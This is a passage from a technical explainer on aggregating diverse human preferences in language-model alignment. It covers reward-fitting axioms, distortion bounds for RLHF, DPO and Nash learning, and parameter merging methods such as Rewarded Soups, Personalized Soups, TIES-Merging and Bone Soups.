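The larger group's parameters are 1 and 4, the smaller group's are −1 and 0, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives about 0.187 and 0.128. Everyone prefers R′ to R, but the fitted reward ranks R higher. The groups disagree about P and Q, whose features differ from the others' far more than R′ differs from R, so comparisons involving P and Q largely determine the fitted parameters. R′ has slightly less of the first feature than R and gains half that amount of the second, so it ranks below R whenever the first parameter is more than half the second, as it is in the fit.

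R and R′ are almost identical, so reversing their order increases the loss only slightly. The theorem shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they occur in trained reward models or how serious they are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result beyond linear rewards.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. They presented the rule as theory rather than as a competitor to RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that can handle incomplete preferences and voting cycles. On synthetic and real data, its rankings violated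 the two axioms less often than those of the linear Bradley-Terry model.

Pareto optimality requires a reward to rank one response above another whenever every voter prefers it. This axiom matters more when the voters are objectives than when they are people, because thousands of people rarely all agree. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle in a model's written guidelines as a voter. If the only principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response is often better than another on all three, and a reward that prefers the worse response is plainly defective.

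### What comparisons reveal about strength of preference

Even a reward that satisfies every axiom about rankings can choose a response with low average utility, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60% of people value response X at 0.6 and response Y at 0.5, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. Most people prefer X, but its average utility is only 0.36, compared with 0.70 for Y, because the majority loses only 0.1 if the model gives Y, while the minority loses 1 if it gives X.

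Whether comparisons show this depends on how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. Assume each person chooses X over Y with probability σ(β(u(X) − u(Y))), where u is that person's utility. Gölz and colleagues use β for this sharpness of choice, which has nothing to do with the β that set the price of leaving the reference model. The results for two values are:

| β | Majority choosing X | Minority choosing X | All comparisons won by X | Fitted reward gap, X minus Y |
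|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% | −0.51 |
| 20 | 88% | almost 0% | 53% | +0.11 |

With β = 5, the majority chooses inconsistently enough to show that its preference is weak, and the better response wins. With β = 20, the majority picks X fairly reliably, and the worse response wins. The switch happens at a β of about 16. Randomness in people's choices is useful here because it provides the only information about how strong their preferences are. If everyone chose with perfect consistency, weak and strong preferences would produce the same choices.

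The randomness helps only if people waver more between responses that they value almost equally. Some of the disagreement among real annotators comes from carelessness and misread instructions, which are not evidence of how much anyone cares.

### Distortion, and why some of it is unavoidable

Gölz and colleagues asked how large this loss of average utility can become. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the developer has as many comparisons as needed. A method's distortion is the worst-case value, over all possible populations, of

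(highest average utility that an allowed policy could achieve) / (average utility of the policy that the method produces)

In the example with β = 20, the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. A method with a distortion of 1 would always find the best policy. If each user gives only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

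when there are many possible responses. This is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large. For a sense of scale, they consider users who choose their least-liked response over their favourite 1% of the time. That implies β ≈ 4.60 and a bound of about 2.34, so in the worst case the best policy would deliver 2.34 times the average utility of the trained one.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons are all uninformative. Let β = 5, and suppose there are 100 responses, one of them special. About 20% of people value the special response at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so it wins 50% of the time overall. Two ordinary responses also split evenly, because everyone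 values them equally.

The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but every comparison is equally likely to go either way. A developer can only guess which response is special, however many people take part. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out as the utility gap grows. A gap of 1 is ten times a gap of 0.1, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from 50%. A small group with strong preferences can therefore have much more at stake than a large group with weak ones, yet only cancel it out in the comparisons.

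Asking each person more questions can help, because two answers from the same person show which preferences go together. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of types in the population, under mild structural conditions. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel. But the extra data help only if the method tracks which person gave each answer. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and other common rules when each user gives several comparisons.

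Repeating the same question also has limits. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that, for a given number of repeats, two populations can produce identical data even though their average utilities rank two options in opposite orders. More repeats shrink the utility gap that can go undetected.

### RLHF and DPO with and without the closeness constraint

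Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable factor, or about 5.5 when β = 4.60, and that it grows at least as fast as β. So when β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that of the best possible method. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

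The loss can be much greater when the policy must stay close to the reference model. Suppose β = 5 and there are three responses, F, G and H. For 97% of people, F is worth 0.2, G is worth 0 and H is worth 1. For the other 3%, G is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The average utilities are 0.194 for F, 0.03 for G and 0.97 for H. H wins almost every comparison, but G beats it slightly more often (3.6% of the time) than F does (3.2%), because the 3% strongly prefer G to H.

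If H appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as F or G, those two small win rates largely determine the rewards, and G scores above F. This ranking matters only if the policy cannot switch to H. Suppose the reference model hardly ever produces H and gives F and G about equal probability. Under a tight enough constraint, training cannot raise H to a useful level, so the choice is between F and G. RLHF moves to G and delivers less than a sixth of the average utility that F would have given. People choose F over G 71% of the time, but this pair is so rare in the data that it has little influence on the fit.

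In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, the loss grows exponentially with β. If the developer chooses the two responses in each pair together rather than independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited at any β.

These results rely on comparison data that look very different from the reference model's own output, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the earlier team, took up this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before the policy is trained. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), their main result is that distortion grows only in proportion to β if both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference model. That is the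 best possible rate, up to a constant factor.

The exponential loss therefore reflects mismatched data more than a flaw in RLHF itself. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers come close to meeting the condition. Those who reuse a public reward model, as Amazon did in *Rufus-Air*, probably do not, because the reward model's training data would have come largely from other models.

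### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A single reward always puts responses in order from best to worst, but a population's preferences may have no such order. Suppose people compare a short answer, a thorough answer and a refusal to a slightly risky question:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Short | Thorough | Refusal |
| 35% | Thorough | Refusal | Short |
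| 25% | Refusal | Short | Thorough |

The short answer beats the thorough one with 65% of the vote, the thorough answer beats the refusal with 75%, and the refusal beats the short answer with 60%. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Whichever response a model always gives, most people would prefer one of the others. The Borda count picks the thorough answer, although 65% of people prefer the short one.

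A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing a response at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. Here it gives the short answer 50% of the time, the refusal 30% and the thorough answer 20%. Compared with always giving the short answer, the lottery gains 0.30 × 0.20 from the refusal (its probability times its winning margin, 60% minus 40%) and loses 0.20 × 0.30 from the thorough answer. The gain and loss cancel out, as they also do when the lottery is compared with always giving either of the other responses.

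Munos and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2024, called Nash learning from human feedback. It replaces the reward with a model of which response people prefer in each pair, and looks for the policy π that solves

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. This is a game between two policies, and in practice developers approach the solution by training a policy against versions of itself. For a single prompt with no closeness penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. With a constraint, both policies must stay close to the reference model.

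Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning exactly matches the lower bound on distortion, whatever the reference model, the closeness limit or the way of sampling pairs. The argument is short. Because the game is symmetric, the solution wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Let a = 1/4 be the slope of the logistic curve at zero and b = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β its average slope between 0 and β. For any two policies with average utilities U₁ and U₂, the first one's win rate satisfies

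win rate − 1/2 ≤ β(a·U₁ − b·U₂)

If the first policy is the Nash solution and the second is the best one, the left-hand side is at least zero, so U₂/U₁ is at most a/b, which equals the unavoidable factor. RLHF lacks this guarantee because its rewards may reflect comparisons with responses that the policy can almost never produce. In the example with F, G and H, Nash learning compares F with G directly and chooses F.

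Despite this guarantee, Nash learning handles intensity of preference poorly. In the example with X and Y, it also chooses X when β = 20, because X wins 53% of comparisons. It also does not divide its answers in proportion to support. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats every other by majority vote, so a response that 51% of people prefer to each alternative gets 100% of the probability. Even in the cycle above, the refusal gets a larger share than the thorough answer, though fewer people rank it first.

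*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes a policy that represents groups in proportion to their size. A system could also show users several answers and let them choose. Sampling repeatedly from the Nash policy would not help in the 51% case, because every sample would be the same. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that such sampling fails the standard it proposes for systems that offer several answers.

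### What the bounds leave out

Distortion describes the worst population that satisfies the assumptions, and real populations may be much easier to serve. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into one comparison, in which the person always chose the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory provides no guarantee. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, the best fixed policy was only 1.28 times as good, on average, as the policy from Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is very different from generating open-ended text, but the result suggests that the bounds are a poor guide to typical losses.

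In the same experiment, Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups, a loss that the average hides. Serving coffees at random gave a worst-group ratio of 1.12, better than the trained policy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) breaks down RLHF's loss by individual because the total does not show who gains and who loses.

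Gölz and colleagues also treat each prompt separately and assume that training can set the best policy for each one. The problems that Ge and colleagues found come from parameters shared across responses, so they would come on top of any distortion. Like the rules for combining group rewards, the distortion calculation also depends on a score of 0.6 meaning the same for one person as for another.

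Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same policy. In the X and Y example, the best single response averages 0.70, but giving each group its favourite would average 0.76. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method for tailoring responses to groups when the developer knows which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. It trains one policy that takes group membership into account and matches the optimal distortion bound for every group at once. In the coffee test, it reduced the worst-group ratio from 1.28 to 1.08.

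## Averaging the parameters of separately trained models

Parameter merging lets developers choose the trade-off between rewards after training. They train a separate model for each reward, then average the models' parameters in whatever proportions they like.

Averaging the parameters of fine-tuned copies of the same model usually gives fluent text and intermediate behaviour. There is no obvious reason for this to work, because a network's output depends on its parameters in a highly nonlinear way, and a network halfway between two good ones could easily produce nonsense. Whether the averaged model is a good compromise depends on what the conflicting preferences are about.

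### The method and its cost

The basic recipe for preference training comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. Every expert starts from the same model and goes through reinforcement learning with a different reward. If θ₁, …, θₙ are the experts' parameters, the merged model has the parameters

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ

where the λs are non-negative and sum to one. The developer tries a range of λs, scores each merged model on validation data (examples held back from training) and keeps the one that does best. "Best" can mean the highest weighted sum of rewards, but the developer could equally apply the max-min rule at this stage, since all the scores are available. The λs don't have to equal the preference weights, although in an image-captioning test Rame and colleagues found that simply setting them equal came close to the best result.

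Without merging, each trade-off needs its own reinforcement-learning run with its own weighted sum of rewards. With weights in steps of 0.1, that means 11 runs for two objectives and 1,001 for five. Merging needs one run per objective, plus the compute to score the mixtures, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single expert.

With low-rank adapters, the developer has to take care over what to average. An adapter changes a layer by the product BA, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out what happens if someone averages the Bs and the As separately and multiplies afterwards. With equal shares, the result is

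¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

when it should be ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Each expert contributes half of what it should, and the last two terms are combinations that neither training run produced. If the factors are single numbers, with B₁ = A₁ = 1 and B₂ = A₂ = −1, both experts make the same change of +1, yet averaging the factors gives zero.

Merging is also used commercially. *Command A* (2025) describes how separate teams at Cohere built expert models for different domains, which were then merged into one model that kept most of each expert's ability. This is easier than combining conflicting preferences, because experts in different domains can complement each other, while experts trained on conflicting preferences give different answers to the same prompt.

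### Two hypotheses about merged models

Rame and colleagues stated two working hypotheses, which they tested rather than assumed. The first is that on every reward R, the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the experts' scores:

R(θ(λ)) ≥ λ₁R(θ₁) + … + λₙR(θₙ)

Suppose one expert scores 0.9 on helpfulness and the other 0.2. Under the hypothesis, an equal merge should score at least 0.55. Choosing an expert at random for each prompt would also score 0.55 on average, so the hypothesis is that merging is never worse than random choice. This property is a form of linear mode connectivity, a term from earlier work on supervised learning. It describes pairs of networks that can be joined by a straight line in parameter space without a drop in performance along the line.

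The second hypothesis is that the merged models are Pareto-optimal and cover the whole front, so that no model reachable by the same kind of training beats them on every reward. If it holds, for any user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, some λ gives the best model available. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so Rame and colleagues compared the merged models with models trained separately on weighted sums of the rewards.

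Their main language tests used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, to write one-sentence summaries of Reuters news stories and Reddit posts. One reward model scored how complete a summary was and the other how faithful it was to the facts. On both datasets the merged models lay above the straight line between the two experts, as the first hypothesis predicts.

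To test the second, Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point. Lower is better, unlike with the usual hypervolume. On the news stories the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training, and on the Reddit posts it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for separate training. Merging was therefore about 8% worse on the news stories and 1% better on the Reddit posts, and it required two training runs. They suspect that merging sometimes does better because averaging removes some of the random variation between runs.

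Completeness and faithfulness are not strongly opposed, since a good summary can have both. The rewards conflicted even less in Rame and colleagues' tests on question answering and assistant dialogue, where all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. When the team used rewards that conflicted more, merging did less well. In image captioning, separate training beat merging when one of the rewards was METEOR, which measures similarity to human captions. Training for METEOR lowered the other scores. In image generation, results also got worse after the team added a reward that tended to fall as image quality rose. The team acknowledges that merging will probably do worse when rewards are completely opposed.

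### How the first hypothesis can hold while the second fails

A model with only two parameters, x and y, is enough to show how a merge can be better than a coin toss and still be a poor compromise. Suppose the losses for two objectives, where lower is better, are

loss 1 = x² + 4y²

loss 2 = 4(1 − x)² + (1 − y)²

The expert for objective 1 sits at (0, 0) and the expert for objective 2 at (1, 1).

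| Model | Position | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Expert 2 | (1, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Equal merge | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Another model | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Choosing between the experts by coin toss would give an average loss of 2.5 on each objective. The equal merge halves that, and the first hypothesis holds for every other mixture too. If expert 2 has a share λ, loss 1 is 5λ², which is never more than the average of 5λ from choosing expert 2 with probability λ. But the model at (0.8, 0.2) is better than the equal merge on both objectives, so the second hypothesis fails. Every mixture of the two experts is worse than some model off the line between them, so only the experts themselves are Pareto-optimal on that line.

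The cause is a difference in curvature, which is how quickly a loss rises as a parameter moves away from its best value. Loss 1 is four times as sensitive to y as to x, and loss 2 is four times as sensitive to x as to y. A good compromise therefore sets x mostly to suit loss 2 and y mostly to suit loss 1. Averaging can't do this because it moves both parameters by the same fraction of the distance between the experts. If the two losses had the same curvature, the straight line between the experts would contain every Pareto-optimal model.

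Rame and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can cost, assuming that the losses are quadratic and that each parameter's effect on them is independent of the others. Let M be the largest ratio between the two losses' curvatures in any parameter, and Δ the loss that each expert incurs on the other's objective. When the objectives count equally and Δ is the same for both, their bound simplifies to

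gap ≤ (Δ/4) · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

where the gap is the difference in average loss between the best merge and the best possible model. Here M is 4 and Δ is 5, which gives 0.45. That is exactly the difference between 1.25 and 0.80, so the example is as bad as the bound allows. Since the equal merge has a loss of Δ/4, the squared term is the share of its loss that a better method could avoid. The share is at most 11% when M is 2, 36% when M is 4 and 67% when M is 10.

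A separate coefficient for each parameter would fix the example by taking 80% of x and 20% of y from expert 2. Rame and colleagues note that an existing method sets coefficients from estimates of curvature, but these are hard to compute for networks with billions of parameters. Other methods try to avoid the problem without estimating curvature. For example, Bone Soups changes the rewards that the experts train on, and sign-based merging checks whether the experts moved a parameter in the same direction.

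### Why a shared starting point and small updates help

Two networks can perform the same computation with their internal units in a different order, in which case averaging them would combine parameters that have unrelated functions. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly avoid this because their units keep the roles they had before fine-tuning. Networks trained separately from scratch generally don't have linear mode connectivity.

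Small updates help because a network's outputs change roughly in proportion to the change in its parameters over a short distance. Averaging the parameters of two nearby experts is then almost the same as averaging their outputs, and the error grows with the square of the distance between them. Small updates also reduce the absolute loss from differing curvature. If the experts in the example were half as far apart, every loss in the table would be a quarter as large. However, 36% of the equal merge's loss would still be avoidable, because the ratio between the curvatures would not have changed.

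When Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training on news summaries and image captioning, merging still worked well. They concluded that merging needed only a shared starting point. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compares adapters for one base model, trained with different algorithms to solve mathematics problems, and measures how well mixtures of them predict the correct answer. For most pairs, the loss changed steadily as the mixture shifted from one adapter to the other. When the mixture shifted toward a model trained with DPO, the loss rose abruptly past the halfway point, with readings of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64.

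Part of that rise comes from how it was measured. The DPO model wrote solutions nearly five times as long as the others, so it gave a low probability to an answer given immediately after the question. According to the paper, averaging damages the model even after allowing for this. The experts differed in their training algorithm rather than in whose preferences they had learned, so the result is mainly a reason to check averaged models rather than rely on their shared starting point.

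### Merging a helpful expert with a harmless one

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more than completeness and faithfulness do. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, trained LLaMA2-7B with DPO on the two parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and scored the results on 200 test prompts with a separate reward model for each objective:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.27 | −0.52 |
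| Helpful expert | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmless expert | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Plain merge of the two | 1.62 | −0.01 |

The merged model did better than the starting model on both objectives, whereas each expert did worse than the starting model on the objective it was not trained for. The merged model also lies far above the straight line between the experts, on which a helpfulness of 1.62 corresponds to a harmlessness of about −1.87. By the standard of the first hypothesis, the merge was a clear success, although Xu and colleagues present it as a failure on harmlessness because their own method scored higher.

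The plain merge did much worse after the team added a third expert, for honesty. It scored 1.28 on helpfulness, −1.38 on harmlessness and 0.68 on honesty. The honesty expert alone scored better on all three, with 1.46, −0.85 and 3.80. That expert is itself one of the possible mixtures, with λ = 1, so the merge is not Pareto-optimal within that set. Other values of λ might have given a better result.

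Xu and colleagues blame the training data. In many of the dataset's response pairs, one response is better on one objective and worse on the other, and training on these pairs pushes the experts' parameters apart. The resulting experts were further apart in every layer than experts trained only on pairs where the objectives agreed, and their updates pointed in less similar directions.

Another limit of a fixed λ is that the merged model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A dangerous request calls for more of the harmless expert, while a request for a recipe calls for more of the helpful one. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) argues that one set of coefficients can therefore be optimal only for some prompts, and instead trains small gating networks to control the mixture. This is more complex than merging, because the system needs the experts' adapters as well as a gate.

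### Personalized Soups

*Rewarded soups* combined rewards that most people would want to satisfy together. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) started from preferences that contradict each other. It used three opposed pairs: answers could be suited to an elementary school pupil or a PhD student, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. A user holds one preference from each pair, which makes eight combinations.

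The team trained six experts from Tulu-7B, an open instruction-following model, one for each preference in three opposing pairs. GPT-4 stood in for human annotators and picked the better of two responses according to one preference at a time. The user chooses one preference from each pair, and the system averages the parameters of the three matching experts, for example those for simple, concise and friendly answers. Because the user chooses between opposites such as friendly and unfriendly, the method never merges their experts, and averaging only has to combine preferences that one answer can satisfy.

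In the evaluation, a judge compared two models' answers to 50 prompts on each of the user's three preferences. The answer that came out ahead on balance won, and ties did not count. GPT-4 judged one round and 24 crowdworkers judged another. The merged models' win rates were:

| Opponent | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B without instructions about preferences | 59.9% | 60.6% |
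| Ordinary RLHF | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Tulu-7B with the preferences in the prompt | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Fine-tuning on good examples for all six preferences | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-objective training | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The last comparison is with a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into the prompt and the three rewards averaged. GPT-4 slightly preferred the merged models, giving them 174 wins and 154 losses, but crowdworkers preferred the single model, giving the merged models 67 wins and 86 losses. Chance could account for both gaps. The human figure of 62.5% for prompting is also doubtful, because the detailed counts of 92 wins and 75 losses give 55.1%. The team also used the same 50 prompts to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated the results of all the trained models.

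When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which answer was better in general, ordinary RLHF beat all the personalized methods. The merged models, the multi-objective model and the model fine-tuned on examples were all about as helpful as the original Tulu-7B, and prompting did considerably worse than the original. A high win rate on style doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the model merged to be simple, concise and friendly answered, "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!"

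Merging has a clearer advantage when new preferences are added. Jang and colleagues introduced sassy and sarcastic styles, which doubled the number of combinations to 16. They trained two more experts for the merged models and retrained the multi-objective model on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as judge, the merged models won 59.1% of the comparisons that were not ties.

### When the experts stand for groups who want opposite answers

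Users in *Personalized Soups* could choose one side of each pair of opposing preferences. A developer who needs one model for two opposed groups has to average the models trained for each side, and the meaning of that average is much less clear.

Any two updates can be split into a part s they share and a part d on which they differ. If group A's expert is the starting model plus s + d, and group B's is the starting model plus s − d, an equal merge is the starting model plus s. The merged model keeps what the two groups' data have in common, such as a conversational tone or a typical length. On questions that divide the groups, what the two experts learned cancels out, and the merged model goes back towards the starting model's behaviour.

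Suppose people ask the model about a policy that group A supports and group B opposes, and that the starting model usually gives a noncommittal answer. Training raises the score that group A's expert gives to supporting the policy before the scores become probabilities, and lowers the score for opposing it. Group B's training does the reverse. If the updates are small enough for averaging parameters to average these scores, the probabilities might be:

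| Model | Support | Noncommittal | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Group A's expert | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Group B's expert | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Equal merge | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Merging the two experts returns the developer to the model they started with. The merge is noncommittal more than twice as often as either expert, although neither group asked for that. Suppose each group values its favourite answer at 1 and the opposite answer at 0. The merge is then a better compromise than a coin toss between the experts only if people value the noncommittal answer above 0.5. If everyone values it at 0.55, the merge gives each group an average of 0.53, compared with 0.51 from the coin toss. If everyone values it at 0.1, the merge gives 0.27 and the coin toss 0.39.

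The first hypothesis can fail even when the experts are close together and averaging works as intended. It holds here only if both groups like the middle answer at least as much as an even chance of getting their favourite. This is often plausible for tone or length, since someone who wants a short answer usually prefers a medium one to a long one. But on a yes-or-no question about abortion or a religious duty, many people on both sides may find a vague answer nearly worthless.

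Experiments with opposed styles fit this account. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reported that mixtures of a model trained on positive film reviews and one trained on negative reviews stayed fluent while the sentiment shifted gradually. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested this more thoroughly in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B towards both ends of five scales, including polite to impolite and formal to informal, and had the mixtures continue 1,000 story prompts three times each.

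A classifier's scores moved smoothly from one end of each scale to the other. They changed almost linearly for politeness, formality and simplicity, but levelled off near one or both ends for sentiment and humour. The mixtures predicted ordinary text at least as well as the worse of the two experts. They also tended to lie closer to the original model than the experts did, which Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis expected because the original is fairly neutral on all five scales.

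In that study, most pairs of opposed experts had updates more similar to each other than to those of experts on other scales, probably because both experts in a pair had trained on text from the same dataset. *Personality Vector* (2025) found similar overlap between experts for high and low levels of five personality traits, and merging experts for all five traits weakened each trait. The updates of opposed experts therefore have a substantial shared part, which survives averaging and probably helps explain why the mixtures stay fluent.

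An average politeness score of 0.5 could come from a model whose answers are all moderately polite, or from one that is polite half the time and rude the other half. A group that wants politeness might accept the first and object strongly to the second. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis reported average scores, which don't distinguish these cases, and did not ask people who prefer one end of a scale what they thought of the middle.

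Federated learning provides more direct evidence about conflicting groups. In federated averaging, a server repeatedly averages the parameters of the participants' models during training. *FedPref* (2025) tested this with participants who weighted the objectives of simulated control tasks differently. In one set of five tasks, compared with letting each participant train alone, averaging lowered the score on three (from 198 to 90, 204 to 89 and 430 to 243), barely changed it on the fourth and raised it from 77 to 91 on the fifth. Results on the worst-affected tasks varied widely, and small control networks may not behave like fine-tuned language models.

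The closest test of averaging models trained on opposite answers used reward models. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), participants with opposing preferences trained a shared reward model by federated averaging. The shared model predicted their choices no better than chance, as expected if the opposing updates cancel out. When one group was larger, averaging in proportion to group size produced a model that adopted the majority's preferences rather than a compromise.

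In the same experiments, the chance-level averaged model became useful after a few further training steps on one participant's own comparisons. It then predicted that participant's choices better than a model trained centrally on their whole group's data. The paper explains that averaging cancels the participants' opposing choices but keeps the distinction they agree on, so a little data is enough to determine which side the model favours. With unequal groups, this no longer worked for the minority, because the shared model had moved too far towards the majority for a few steps to reverse. The paper's remedy is to identify the groups during training and sample participants so that both sides count equally.

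## Preparing models for merging and repairing them afterwards

Plain averaging can cancel out what the expert models learned or miss better compromises, so developers have tried changing the rule that combines the parameters, training experts that merge more easily, and training the merged model further. Almost all the tests concern conflicts between objectives, or between skills such as mathematics and coding, so how well these methods would work for groups of people who disagree has to be inferred from how the methods operate.

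### Interference at one parameter

Suppose three experts change the same parameter by +0.30, +0.10 and −0.25. The average is +0.05, a smaller change than any expert made. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, call this interference and propose a different rule. It first trims each expert's update, usually keeping the largest 20% of the changes and resetting the rest to zero. It then adds up the remaining changes to each parameter and notes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, scales the result and adds it to the starting model. Here the total is +0.15, so the rule discards the third expert's negative change and averages the other two, which gives +0.20 before scaling.

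The election depends on the size of the changes, not the number of experts. If the third change were −0.45, the total would be −0.05 and the merged change would be −0.45, even though the other two experts' changes were positive. *SimMerge* (2026) explains that with only two experts, the merge keeps the change that is larger in size wherever the signs conflict. Changes of +0.30 and −0.29 give +0.30, but if the second change were −0.31, the result would be −0.31.

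Yadav and colleagues tested the rule on T5-large models, each fine-tuned for one of seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection. The separate models averaged 88.8 on these tasks. A plain average of their parameters scored 59.6, and merging them by sign election with fixed settings scored 74.4. Sign election accounts for only part of the gain. In tests on the smaller T5-base, leaving out the election lowered the score from 74.5 to 73.1, and leaving out the scaling lowered it to 72.0.

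Better signs could help much more. In another set of 11 tasks, taking the signs from a model trained on all the tasks together raised the merged model's score from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. But finding those signs required the joint training that merging is supposed to replace.

When experts represent tasks, there is a good case for discarding the opposing change, because a paraphrase expert's change to a parameter that matters for question answering is probably incidental. But if the experts represent groups of people, the −0.25 may reflect what the third group wanted. The size of a group's changes is also a poor guide to the number of people in it, since it depends on how long the expert trained and probably on how far the group's preferences are from the starting model's behavior.

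The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If one group's expert changes a parameter by +0.15 and another's changes it by −0.25, the second wins. If the developer splits the first group in two and both new experts change the parameter by +0.15, the first group wins.

A group may lose the vote at one parameter and win it at the next, and no single parameter encodes a group's view on an issue. The merged model therefore mixes changes from different experts, and it's hard to predict whose preferences it will follow. Conflicting signs are also weak evidence of conflicting preferences, because Yadav and colleagues found them even between models fine-tuned for the same task.

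### Bone Soups: training experts on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, keep the averaging but change what the experts learn. Each expert trains on a mixture of all the rewards, with a share β for its main objective and the rest divided equally among the others. With two objectives and β = 0.7, the experts' rewards are

h₁ = 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ and h₂ = 0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂

The two-parameter example from the previous section shows why training each expert on a mixture of the losses can help. Experts trained on 70/30 mixtures of the two losses end up at about (0.63, 0.10) and (0.90, 0.37), instead of (0, 0) and (1, 1). Merging them equally gives a loss of about 0.805 on each objective, compared with 1.25 for merging the single-loss experts and 0.80 for the best compromise. Each mixture-trained expert is already a good compromise, and the straight line between them stays close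 to the curve of best compromises.

The preference weights can no longer serve directly as merging coefficients, because each expert already contains some of both objectives. For a user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the developer solves

0.7λ₁ + 0.3λ₂ = 0.6

0.3λ₁ + 0.7λ₂ = 0.4

which gives λ₁ = 0.75 and λ₂ = 0.25. With more objectives, the same calculation uses the inverse of the matrix of reward shares. Xie and colleagues choose β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training each version for a fifth of the full run and comparing hypervolumes.

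The method works less well for users with one-sided preferences. If someone cares only about the first objective, the equations give λ₁ = 1.75 and λ₂ = −0.75, so the merged model lies past the first expert, away from the second. In the two-parameter example, the merged model then has a loss of 0.23 on the first objective, while an expert trained on that objective alone would have none.

Xie and colleagues compared their method with plain merging on six pairs of objectives. They used LLaMA-2 7B for the first three and the smaller T5-large for question answering:

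| Trade-off | Hypervolume, plain merging | Hypervolume, Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Summaries: faithful and generally preferred | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Answers: factual and relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Answers: complete and relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Answers: factual and complete | 0.17 | 0.20 |

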